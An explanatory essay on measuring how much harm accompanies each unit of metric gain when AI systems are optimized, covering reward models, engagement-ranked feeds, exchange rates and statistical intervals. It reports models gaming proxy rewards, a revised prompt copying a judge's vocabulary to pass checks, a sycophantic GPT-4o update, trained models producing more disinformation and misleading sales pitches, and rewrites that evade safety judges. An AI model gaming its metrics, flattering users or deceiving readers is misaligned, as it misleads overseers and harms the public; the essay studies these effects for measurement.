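# Measuring how much harm is bought per unit of metric gain during optimization

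## Proxy metrics, targets and side-effect harms

Developers improve AI systems largely by raising metrics, such as the score an automatic judge gives a chatbot's answers, the share of customers who prefer one sales pitch to another, or the minutes people spend on a social media feed. Each metric stands in for something harder to measure, and sometimes a harm it leaves out grows as the metric rises. The two changes then look like a trade-off, and it makes sense to ask how much harm came with each unit of gain.

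In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had Qwen3-8B, a small language model with public weights, write social media posts about news articles. Another language model played twenty users with different personas, who compared two posts about the same article, gave their thoughts and picked a favourite. El and Zou then trained Qwen on the winning posts and the users' thoughts. The trained model beat the original in 57.5% of contests, 7.5 percentage points above an even split. GPT-4o, a larger model, checked the posts for disinformation, and the share it flagged rose from 1.66% before training to 4.79% after. Some of the errors were small. For example, a post from a trained model said 80 people had died in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, when the article reported at least 78 dead. Such harmful behaviour appeared even when the instructions told the models to stay truthful.

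A gain of 7.5 points in win rate came with 3.1 more points of disinformation, or about 0.41 points of disinformation per point of win rate. This ratio does not show whether a smaller gain would have brought proportionally less disinformation.

Measuring harm per unit of metric gain requires distinguishing three quantities. The proxy metric is the measurable quantity that the optimization increases, here the win rate with simulated users. The target is what the designers or the public want, which the proxy metric stands in for. Side-effect harm is measured separately from the proxy metric, here as the share of posts with disinformation. The target is the hardest to define because it depends on whose wants count. A company that runs the account wants attention from real people, while its readers presumably want posts that are both interesting and true. By the readers' standard, a false post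 is a failure of quality as well as a harm, but the harm still needs its own measurement because livelier prose can make up for a false death toll in an overall judgment of quality.

### Reward models and what systems do with them

Much of the evidence on proxy metrics comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of shaping a chatbot's answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Next, they collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which gives each answer to a prompt a single numerical score. Finally, they optimize the language model to produce answers that score higher. RLHF is now one of several training stages, and developers also train models on problems where a program can check the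 answer.

The reward model needs no one to grade an answer on a scale. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, which *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, is that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

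P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the answers people chose score higher than the ones they rejected. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding ten to every reward would not change the predictions, and the zero point is arbitrary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore recentres each of its reward models so that the starting language model's average reward is zero. A reward of 1.3, which has no meaning on its own, can then be read as a gain over that average.

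Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimize against a reward model. The system generates n answers to a prompt, scores them and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the language model. In reinforcement learning, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. The training in El and Zou's experiment combined elements of both methods. It selected the better of two posts, as best-of-n would with n = 2, and then changed the model to write more like the selected post.

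### Feeds that rank by predicted engagement

A social media feed does the same with posts that people have already written. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that platforms use engagement as a proxy metric because it is easy to measure. A company may want revenue, contented users or even a healthier public debate, but it has no good way to measure how showing one post to one person at one moment affects any of these. It can see at once whether the person clicked, liked or kept watching. Another essay from the institute adds that platforms also favor engagement because session length and return visits represent attention they can sell to advertisers. The choice of engagement measure matters too. YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012, when it switched to expected watch time because misleading thumbnails had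 become ubiquitous.

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes how the feed on X, formerly Twitter, ranked posts, according to code the company released in 2023. For each request, the system gathered about 1,500 candidate posts and narrowed the pool with a simple model. A neural network then predicted the probability that the user would respond to each remaining post in various ways, such as replying, reposting or liking. The system multiplied each probability by a fixed weight and sorted the posts by the sum. A reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5.

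Suppose the network gives one post a 2% chance of a reply, 1% of a repost and 5% of a like. Its score from these actions is 0.27 + 0.01 + 0.025, or about 0.31. A second post has only a 0.5% chance of a reply but a 10% chance of a repost and 30% of a like, and it scores about 0.32. The second post ranks higher although readers are a quarter as likely to reply to it. The weights reflect the platform's judgment of what each action is worth, and X cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0 in the set it published in August 2026. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes LinkedIn's feed as having the same general form, with predictions of long dwell time alongside likes, comments and shares.

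Scores used to rank posts can include some harms. The documentation that X (2026) published with its code lists predicted blocks, mutes and reports, all with negative weights. These cover harms that the viewer notices and acts on. A false rumour that its readers enjoy would draw few blocks, mutes or reports, and the person the rumour is about may never see the post. The score leaves out harm of this kind, so it has to be measured separately.

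Two studies also provide direct evidence that engagement is a loose proxy for what users want. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) had participants configure feeds around values they chose, and found no correlation between the order of posts in those feeds and in their engagement feeds. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults clearly distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts they thought an ideal feed should put first. Stated values are also imperfect evidence, since people may be describing the reader they would like to be. A feed that departs from its users' values has missed a target, but this doesn't show that it has harmed them.

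### A shortfall in quality is different from harm

Nobody can read off the target directly, so experimenters use a gold reward: the score of a trusted judge that stands in for the target and that the optimization never touches. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as this judge. It labelled pairs of answers, and from the labels they trained smaller reward models to serve as proxies. They then optimized language models against a proxy and scored the results with both. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. The later stage, with the proxy metric still rising and the gold reward falling, is overoptimization. (The curves they fitted to it come later.)

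This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." "Target" here means what people optimize, which is the proxy metric. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. An overoptimized model does earn higher reward on new examples, and the problem is what the reward measures. Not every flaw in a proxy causes this problem. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. Its values are wrong, but it ranks all answers correctly, so selecting by it does no harm.

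The shortfall is the gap between the improvement in the proxy metric and the improvement in the gold reward, on a common scale. It measures how much of the apparent progress was illusory, but not whether anyone is worse off. Wahi reports a production system in which a revised prompt raised the share of the system's explanations that passed an automatic judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision had copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system identified defects with the same precision as before. By that measure, the whole gain was illusory, but users were no worse off.

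Harm can also grow while quality, as people judge it, improves. El and Zou trained a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. Human participants then compared pairs of pitches and chose the trained model's as more likely to make them buy in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), which is progress if the seller's target is persuasion. Meanwhile, the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in a thousand. That rise is too small to be strong evidence alone, but it shows how training can do well on a human preference check without reducing a harm.

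There are two reasons to expect this. First, a gold reward is usually an average over many answers, so a harm that appears in a few answers per hundred barely moves it when better writing is raising the scores of the rest. Second, the judge may not know about the harm or may not be the one who suffers it. A buyer cannot object to an invented detail without knowing that someone invented it, and a third party who suffers from a false post has no say in the comparison. El and Zou note that the public typically bears the harm from deceptive marketing and disinformation, while the organizations that deploy the systems answer for it only when a court finds them liable. Judges' mistakes can also affect the gold reward itself. Gao and colleagues point out that people who label answers sometimes choose one that only appears to match what they want, an error their experiment does not capture.

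On 25 April 2025, OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o that made the model agree with almost anything users told it. It withdrew the update three days later. According to Lambert's account of OpenAI's review, the new version had done well on offline benchmarks and users had preferred it in comparison tests. Expert testers said that it "felt off", but no evaluation before deployment measured sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with users). More testing of general preference would probably have supported the mistaken decision to release the update.

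### How hard the system has been pushed

Harm and shortfall both depend on optimization pressure, meaning how far the system has been optimized for the proxy metric. The easiest measures are the number of training steps in reinforcement learning and the number of samples n in best-of-n. Both are exact, but they have no common unit, so it isn't obvious how many training steps are equivalent to choosing among a hundred samples.

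Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, offers a common unit. One draws answers from the optimized model, takes the logarithm of each answer's probability under that model, subtracts the logarithm of its probability under the starting model, and averages the differences. With natural logarithms the result is in nats. Identical models have a divergence of zero, and the figure grows as the optimized model favours answers that the starting model would rarely give. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues compute it as

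KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 1.4 nats for 10 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Wahi treats the same expression as an upper bound. Since the logarithm grows slowly, even an enormous number of samples leaves the output fairly close to the starting model. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

KL divergence works well for tracking a single method during optimization, but Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare methods, because reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-n for similar results. A model can drift a long way in directions that affect neither the proxy nor the true reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially. The second possibility matters most for harm, because a model that begins to invent one figure in every thirty posts has not moved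 far on average.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests the proxy score as an alternative to KL divergence for measuring how much optimization has occurred. Plotting gold reward against proxy score made reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling look much more alike, though reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores and later reached a higher peak gold reward. The proxy score is also useful for weighing harm against gain because it is the gain the developer was after.

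### Worse off than what?

To say that a change caused harm, one needs something to compare it with. In 2022 Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm*, gave a formal version of the most widely accepted definition in philosophy: an action harms a person if that person would have been better off had it not happened. They compare the outcome with what would have followed from a chosen default action, and count only the losses:

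harm = average of max(0, well-being under the default − well-being under the action)

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%, so the survival rate is the same. But half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have lived without it, so its harm is 0.1 per patient, while the first treatment's harm is zero. A change to a feed can likewise leave average satisfaction unchanged while helping some people and hurting others.

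The default has to suit the question. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo for judging a medicine and standard clinical practice for judging a negligent decision. A company about to launch a new ranking formula would naturally use its current formula as the default. A regulator who wants to know whether ranked feeds harm teenagers might compare them with a chronological feed, or with no feed, and could get a very different figure for the same product. In El and Zou's social media experiment, the default is the untrained model. Disinformation appeared in 1.66% of its posts and 4.79% of the trained model's, so the harm attributable to training is the increase of 3.13 percentage points.

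Even that increase is a net figure, since training may have corrected some posts that the original model got wrong while introducing errors into others that it got right. The two percentages show only that the share of articles on which a false post replaced an accurate one is between 3.13% and 4.79%. Narrowing that range would require comparing the posts article by article. How many people the false posts would leave worse off also depends on how many readers see them, how many believe them and what those readers do next, and a simulation with twenty invented users cannot measure any of these.

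## Ways to define the exchange rate

The rate of about 0.4 points of disinformation per point of win rate in El and Zou's experiment is an average over the whole of training. Finding out whether the later part of training did more harm than the earlier part would take measurements along the way, on saved copies of the model called checkpoints. Let M be the metric and H the harm, and let M₀ and H₀ be their values before optimization began. The exchange rate can then mean any of the following:

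average rate = (H − H₀) / (M − M₀)

marginal rate = dH/dM, or in practice the change in H since the last checkpoint divided by the change in M

elasticity = percentage change in H / percentage change in M

In the invented run below, M is a model's win rate against a fixed rival and H is the share of its outputs that contain a false claim, both in percent. The elasticities are for each step.

| Checkpoint | M | H | Average rate | Marginal rate | Elasticity |
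|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1.0 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 54 | 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 57 | 1.8 | 0.11 | 0.2 | 9 |
| 4 | 59 | 3.0 | 0.22 | 0.6 | 19 |
| 5 | 60 | 5.0 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 39 |

The average rate is useful to someone who must choose between the final model and the original, such as a customer who can only accept or refuse an update. The marginal rate helps a developer decide whether to keep training and which checkpoint to release. Elasticity has no units, so it allows rough comparisons between metrics as different as win rates and minutes watched.

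### What the last step cost

The final step of the run brought a tenth of the total gain and half of the added harm. Someone who saw only the final average of 0.40 would have no way of knowing this. The average rate is the mean of the marginal rates, with each step weighted by its share of the gain:

0.4 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.40

When gains shrink towards the end of a run, the average gives little weight to the marginal rates of the last steps, so it can stay well below them. Here the last step's rate is five times the average.

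Using the average rate instead of the rate for each step can change which checkpoint a developer releases. Suppose the developer will accept at most 0.5 points of false claims per point of win rate. The final average is below that limit, so a developer who checked only the average would release checkpoint 5. But the steps to checkpoints 4 and 5 added 0.6 and 2.0 points of false claims per point of win rate, both above the limit, so checkpoint 3 is the better choice.

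Health economists face the same problem when they divide the cost of a treatment by the health it brings. *Cost effectiveness analysis in health care* (Donaldson, Currie and Mitton, 2002) gives a well-known example. In the 1970s the American Cancer Society recommended testing stool samples up to six times for signs of colon cancer. The first round would find about 66 of an expected 72 cancers and the second another 5.5, leaving almost none for the other four. Six rounds cost an average of $2,451 per cancer found, but the sixth round added $13,190 to the bill, or more than $47 million per extra cancer.

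Brown and Burrows (1990) disputed this figure in *The sixth stool guaiac test*, subtitled "$47 Million that never was". The figure is fragile because it depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. In the calculation, each round catches about eleven in twelve of the cancers still undetected, so the sixth finds about 0.0003 of a cancer. If each round caught only half, the sixth would find about one, and the same $13,190 would come to roughly $12,000 per cancer. Marginal rates late in an optimization run have the same weakness, since they are calculated by dividing by a very small gain.

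Marginal rates also depend on the spacing of the checkpoints. Without checkpoint 4, the last step of the invented run would go from 57 to 60, and its rate would be 1.07 instead of 2.0. With only the first and last checkpoints, the marginal rate would equal the average.

The previous checkpoint isn't always the right comparison either. Graves, McKinnon and colleagues (2005), in *Re-interpreting the data on the cost and effectiveness of population screening*, give an invented example in which one treatment costs $145,000 and gains 150 years of life, while another costs $300,000 and gains 250. The more expensive treatment costs $1,200 per year of life compared with doing nothing. But since the cheaper one is available, choosing the more expensive one means paying $1,550 for each additional year. Graves and colleagues also reanalysed an Australian study that had recommended screening by colonoscopy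 on the basis of average rates alone. Other methods saved more years of life for less money, and they estimated that following the recommendation would waste between A$17 million and A$87 million a year. A developer with models from several training runs can likewise discard any model that another beats on both metric and harm, then calculate marginal rates between those that remain.

### Relative and absolute changes in harm

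Harm grew by 67% in each of the last two steps of the invented run, but the first increase added 1.2 points and the second added 2.0 because it started from a higher level. Equal percentage increases can differ much more than this. If a model produces a million answers, a doubling of harm from 1% to 2% means 10,000 more harmful answers, while a doubling from 20% to 40% means 200,000 more. If both doublings came with the same metric gain, the second would add twenty times as much harm per unit of gain, assuming that the harmful answers are equally bad.

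El and Zou's results for Qwen show the reverse, with similar absolute increases but very different relative ones. Populist rhetoric in its campaign messages rose 3.18 points, from 26.69% to 29.87%, and disinformation in its social media posts rose 3.13 points. The relative increases were 11.9% and 188.6%, and they differ almost entirely because disinformation was much rarer to begin with. The paper's abstract reports the 188.6% alongside a "7.5% engagement boost", which is a gain in percentage points. Dividing one by the other would give about 25, but that number has no useful meaning because it mixes a relative change with an absolute one.

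Relative changes are generally more stable than absolute changes when the starting risk differs, according to *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline for medical researchers. If the same holds for language models, a relative increase measured on one model would better predict what similar training would do to another. The guideline still recommends reporting both, because relative changes alone can make an effect on a rare outcome seem larger than it is. According to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*, past reviews found that only 8% to 20% of trials reported both.

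A relative change also depends on what one counts. The share of Qwen's posts without disinformation fell from 98.34% to 95.21%, a relative fall of only 3.2%. The absolute change is 3.13 points whether one counts the posts with disinformation or those without it.

Elasticity has these problems and one more: it also requires a percentage change in the metric, which depends on where the metric's zero point is. In the last step of the invented run, the win rate rose from 59 to 60, or 1.7%, which gives an elasticity of 39. But a win rate of 50 is an even split, so the metric could equally be the model's lead over an even split. That lead rose from 9 points to 10, or 11%, which gives an elasticity of 6. A reward-model score has an arbitrary zero point, so percentage changes and elasticities are meaningless for it.

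### When the sign misleads

The rate is 0.5 if the metric rises by 2 and harm rises by 1, and also if the metric falls by 2 and harm falls by 1. A high rate is bad when both rise, because each unit of gain brings a lot of harm, but good when both fall, because each unit of metric given up removes a lot of harm.

Negative rates are even harder to interpret. A rate of −0.5 could mean that the metric rose by 2 while harm fell by 1, which is the best kind of outcome, or that the metric fell by 2 while harm rose by 1, which is the worst. The size of a negative rate doesn't show how good a change is either. A change that cuts harm by 2 has a rate of −2 if it raises the metric by 1 and a rate of −0.5 if it raises the metric by 4, even though the second result is better.

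Abbott, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Economic evaluation*, warn that readers of health studies may wrongly assume that a negative cost per unit of health is always good. *A Systematic Review of WTA-WTP Disparity for Dental Interventions* describes the usual solution. Analysts calculate a ratio only when costs and health move in the same direction. Otherwise, they accept any treatment that improves health and saves money, and reject any that worsens health and costs more.

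*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stopping rule that has this problem. The rule applies to a model that repeatedly revises its own answers. It divides the gain in quality by "drift", an index of how far the answers have moved from the original ones, both since the start and for the latest cycle. These ratios are the inverses of the average and marginal rates, with drift in place of harm. If the latest ratio is small or negative, the paper advises stopping or going back to an earlier version, because the answers have drifted without improving. But a cycle that raised quality and reduced drift would also have a negative ratio, so the rule would stop a run that was going well. Such an outcome occurred when El and Zou trained Llama to write social media posts. The trained model beat the original in 52.4% of contests, and disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

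Reporting the two changes as a pair, together with the starting level of harm, avoids this problem. In the invented run, the metric rises 10 points and harm rises 4 points from 1%. With several checkpoints, plotting H against M is better still. The average rate is the slope of a straight line from the starting point to a given checkpoint, and the marginal rate is the slope between neighbouring checkpoints. *Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* draws the ratio of cost to health in the same way as the average rate. The curve for the invented run is almost flat at first and steep at the end. Any checkpoint below and to the right of the start is better on both measures, and any checkpoint above and to the left is worse on both.

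A plot also shows when harm rises and then falls. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models on ordinary material such as school mathematics and science questions. They tested the models on 1,840 unsafe requests after each of five passes through the data. Accuracy rose throughout for nearly all models and tasks, but the share of harmful responses generally rose during the first two passes and then fell. In the two largest models, that share ended close to where it had started, so their average rate over the whole run would be near zero, although the marginal rate was positive early on and negative later.

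Some of the swings in that experiment came from how harm was measured. Models trained to answer multiple-choice or yes/no questions sometimes replied to unsafe requests with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, the model that judged the responses, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

### Subtracting scores and adding harms

An exchange rate can divide quantities in different units, such as points of disinformation per point of win rate. The shortfall subtracts one improvement from another, so both must be on the same scale. Suppose a proxy score rises by 2 and the gold reward by 1, which gives an apparent shortfall of 1. If the developer multiplied every proxy score by ten, best-of-n sampling would still pick the same answers, but the shortfall would become 19. Wahi therefore defines the gap between proxy and true reward only for rewards with a declared common scale, and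 advises also reporting both scores separately. Adding a constant to the proxy changes this gap too, but not the shortfall, because subtracting the starting score cancels the constant.

One possible common scale is the chance that a person would prefer the new answer to the old one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 2 on the proxy predicts an 88% chance and a lead of 1 on the gold reward predicts 73%, so the shortfall is 15 percentage points. This works only if both scores predict their judges' preferences accurately. If the proxy scores were multiplied by ten, they would predict near-certainty for the same pair of answers, and the conversion would be wrong.

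Adding several harms into one total also requires a common scale, which severity weights are meant to supply:

H = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

Here each h is the frequency of one harm and each w is its weight. Suppose an update to a chatbot cuts insulting replies by 3 percentage points and raises false medical advice by 1. With equal weights, total harm falls by 2. If one piece of false advice counts as much as five insults, total harm rises by 2. The break-even point is three insults, where total harm doesn't change. A developer who reports this point lets readers apply their own judgment of severity.

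Even if everyone accepts the weights, the formula counts the thousandth false answer as no worse than the first. It also lets a fall in one harm offset a rise in another, even if different people suffer them. For example, a drop in rude replies to some users can offset a rise in false medical advice to patients who gain nothing from that politeness.

Health economists derive their weights from choices people say they would make. Abbott and colleagues give the example of asking whether someone would rather live ten years in poor health or two in excellent health. A person who finds these equally good is treating a year in poor health as worth 0.2 of a year in excellent health. Analysts then add up the weighted years, so two years at a weight of 0.5 count as one year in perfect health. The drift index in *SAHOO* is also a weighted sum, of changes in meaning, vocabulary, format and the overall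 distribution of answers. But Sahoo and colleagues choose the weights that best reproduce experts' judgments of whether an answer has drifted, so a signal can get a large weight because it helps detect drift, even if it is a poor measure of how much damage the drift does.

Even a single harm is usually measured as an average over many prompts. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) measures how much fine-tuning lowers the log-probability of a safe answer to each prompt. It proves that a model can stay within a limit on the average drop and still get worse on a substantial share of prompts. For example, an average drop of 0.1 nats could mean that the safe answer became about 10% less likely on every prompt, or that it became 63% less likely on one prompt in ten and stayed the same on the rest. The exchange rate would be the same in both cases.

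## Estimating the ratio from noisy data

The win rates and harm rates in the invented run were taken as exact. A real study estimates both from a limited number of outputs, and repeating it with new prompts would give somewhat different figures. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. Even modest errors can make an exchange rate useless, because its denominator, the gain, may be close to zero.

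Suppose a developer measures a gain of 2.0 points in win rate, with a standard error of 0.8, and 1.0 point of added harm, with a standard error of 0.3. The estimated exchange rate is 0.5 points of harm per point of gain. Holding harm at 1.0 point, the rate would be 0.28 if the true gain were two standard errors higher, at 3.6, and 2.5 if it were two standard errors lower, at 0.4. The rate would rise to 10 if the true gain were 0.1, but would be −10 if the win rate had really fallen by 0.1.

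Averaging the ratios from repeated experiments doesn't solve the problem. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains that a ratio has no expected value if its denominator follows a normal distribution. Suppose three training runs each add 1 point of harm and gain 2.0, 0.1 and 3.9 points on the metric. Their ratios of harm to gain are 0.5, 10 and 0.26, which average 3.6. Dividing the average harm by the average gain gives 0.5.

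### Fieller's method

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The usual recipe, an estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly for ratios because their errors are so lopsided. The statistician E. C. Fieller published a better method in 1940, which tests each possible exchange rate R against the data. If R is the true rate, the added harm ΔH should equal R times the gain ΔM, apart from sampling error. The difference ΔH − R × ΔM should therefore be close to zero. When the errors in gain and harm are independent, its standard error is

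√(s_H² + R² × s_M²)

where s_H and s_M are the standard errors of the harm and the gain. The interval contains every R that puts the difference within 1.96 standard errors of zero.

In the example, a rate of 2 gives a difference of 1.0 − 2 × 2.0 = −3.0, with a standard error of 1.63. That is 1.84 standard errors from zero, so 2 belongs in the interval. A rate of 3 gives −5.0, which is 2.07 standard errors from zero, so 3 does not. Solving for the rates exactly on the boundary gives

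R = [ΔM × ΔH ± √(ΔM² × ΔH² − (ΔM² − 1.96² × s_M²)(ΔH² − 1.96² × s_H²))] / (ΔM² − 1.96² × s_M²)

With these numbers, R = (2.00 ± 1.73) / 1.54, and the interval runs from about 0.18 to 2.42. The simpler delta method, which approximates the ratio with a straight line, gives 0.01 to 0.99. A developer who relied on it would wrongly rule out two points of harm per point of gain.

If both measurements come from the same outputs, their errors may be correlated, and the expression under the square root in the standard error needs another term, −2R times the covariance of the errors. A correlation of 0.5 would narrow the interval to 0.24–1.75.

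With a standard error of 1.1 on the gain, the interval is no longer bounded. The measured gain is then only 1.8 standard errors from zero, so the true gain could be arbitrarily small and the rate arbitrarily large. The data are compatible with every rate above 0.16 and every rate below −6.3, with negative rates corresponding to a small loss in the metric. This is still informative because it means that either each point of gain came with at least 0.16 points of harm or the metric did not rise.

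Unbounded intervals are sometimes necessary. Franz cites proofs that any method that always gives bounded intervals can miss the true ratio far more often than it should. Publishing only the ratios with bounded intervals causes the same problem. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses Fieller intervals for percentage changes in engagement at Meta. Another option is to report net benefit, the gain minus a weighted harm, which involves no division.

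Sample size can determine whether the interval is bounded. A win rate near 50% has a standard error of 1.1 points after about 2,100 independent contests and 0.8 points after about 3,900. Marginal rates need far more data because they are computed from smaller gains. The last step of the invented run raised the win rate from 59% to 60%. For a measured gain of that size, the interval would be unbounded unless the developer ran more than 18,000 contests at each checkpoint.

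### Errors in the harm detector

Researchers often use a language model to detect harm, as El and Zou did with GPT-4o, and a larger sample does not remove its mistakes. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of harmful outputs, and a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it also flags 1% of harmless ones. Then

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

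If 1% of outputs are harmful, the detector correctly flags 0.90% of all outputs and wrongly flags 0.99%, for a total of 1.89%. If 2% are harmful, it flags 2.78%, so a doubling of harm looks like a 47% increase. The measured absolute rise is much less distorted, at 0.89 percentage points instead of 1, because nearly all the false alarms appear in both measurements and cancel out.

Rearranging the formula gives a correction known as the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

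true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the second measurement this is (2.78% − 1%) / 0.89, which recovers the true 2%. In practice the developer has to estimate the detector's error rates by comparing its labels with human labels on a calibration set. Small calibration sets work poorly for rare harms because the estimates are imprecise. Two false alarms among 200 harmless outputs would be compatible with a false-positive rate anywhere from 0.1% to 3.6%, a range wider than the 2% harm rate itself.

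In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested the correction on a simulated judge that accepted 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. Their intervals, which allowed for sampling error in both the 1,000 judged answers and the 200 human labels, contained the true accuracy in about 95% of 10,000 repetitions. Intervals based on the raw scores almost never did, except at a few levels of accuracy. They also corrected the win rates of six chatbots on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers. The intervals were again reliable, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, far too wide to establish a gain like the 7.5 points in El and Zou's experiment.

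The correction assumes that the detector's error rates stay the same, but optimization can change them. Suppose training leaves harm at 1% but gives the model a more dramatic style, which raises the detector's false-positive rate from 1% to 2%. The flagged share rises to 2.88%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives a harm estimate of 2.1%, about twice the true rate.

A change in style can also hide harm. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, in several styles. When it rewrote them as stories, a human annotator agreed with all the original labels, but the share of harmful responses that one widely used safety judge missed rose from 12% to 36%. Another judge, LLaMA Guard 3, missed only 2% of the harmful stories. If the detector in the example lost 24 points of sensitivity in this way, correcting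 with the old rates would make a true rise from 1% to 2% look like a rise to less than 1.5%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that applying the same correction to two models can make a comparison worse when the judge makes different errors on each. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but a judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33.0 points behind (interval 19.4 to 49.3). The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, so the correction divided by a small number and magnified the mismatch.

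The remedy is to have people label random samples of outputs from both the starting model and the optimized one, and to estimate the detector's error rates separately for each. This takes more labeling and cannot make up for a poor detector. When Fiedler corrected each model separately with the same formula, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A method that relied mainly on the human labels, and used the judge only to refine the estimate, did better. It estimated that Gemma was 14.9 points ahead, which had the right sign but was too large.

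### Rare and severe harms

A harm that appears in one output in 10,000 can matter more than a common one if it is severe enough. A test that finds no such event can only put an upper limit on its rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no event in n independent outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after 3,000 clean outputs, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. A system that gives a million answers a day could still average up to 1,000 events a day. To establish a rate below one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million clean outputs, or 3.3 million if the detector catches only 90% of events.

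The same bound applies to the exchange rate. Suppose the gain is exactly 2 points and the optimized model produces 3,000 clean outputs. Severe harm could still have risen by up to 0.1 points, or 0.05 points per point of gain. If one severe event counts as much as 1,000 false claims, this upper limit is equivalent to 50 points of false claims per point of gain.

Detecting a change takes more data than setting an upper limit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rate of harmful outputs from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 2,300 outputs from each model. For a rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the developer needs about 235,000. If 1 in 10,000 outputs is harmful, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 100 false alarms for every real event, so people would have to check the outputs it flagged.

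In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of samples needed by altering a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then sampling from this unsafe version. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version, so an answer that the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give counts as a thousandth of an event. This technique, called importance sampling, matched ordinary estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

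The experiment also shows how much testing only one answer per prompt can miss. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million, but the worst of 25 rewordings raised it to 28%. A precise estimate for one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to what users will encounter. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and errors by the judge that labels the answers carry over into its estimates.

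Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address the variation between prompts. They estimate each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer, then extrapolate from the highest probabilities in a small test set to the highest in a larger one. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a serious risk, but not to show whether optimization has doubled it.

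### Harms that take longer than the test

Companies often judge a change after a short test. Nie and colleagues at Meta, for example, measured engagement with new versions of a social chatbot over seven days. Engagement can rise immediately, while a slower harm has barely begun in that time. Suppose the harm appears at a constant rate among the people it will eventually affect, after an average of ten weeks. A one-week test would catch about 10% of the eventual harm, so a true exchange rate of 0.5 would be measured as about 0.05. If the harm required many weeks of use, the test might catch none of it.

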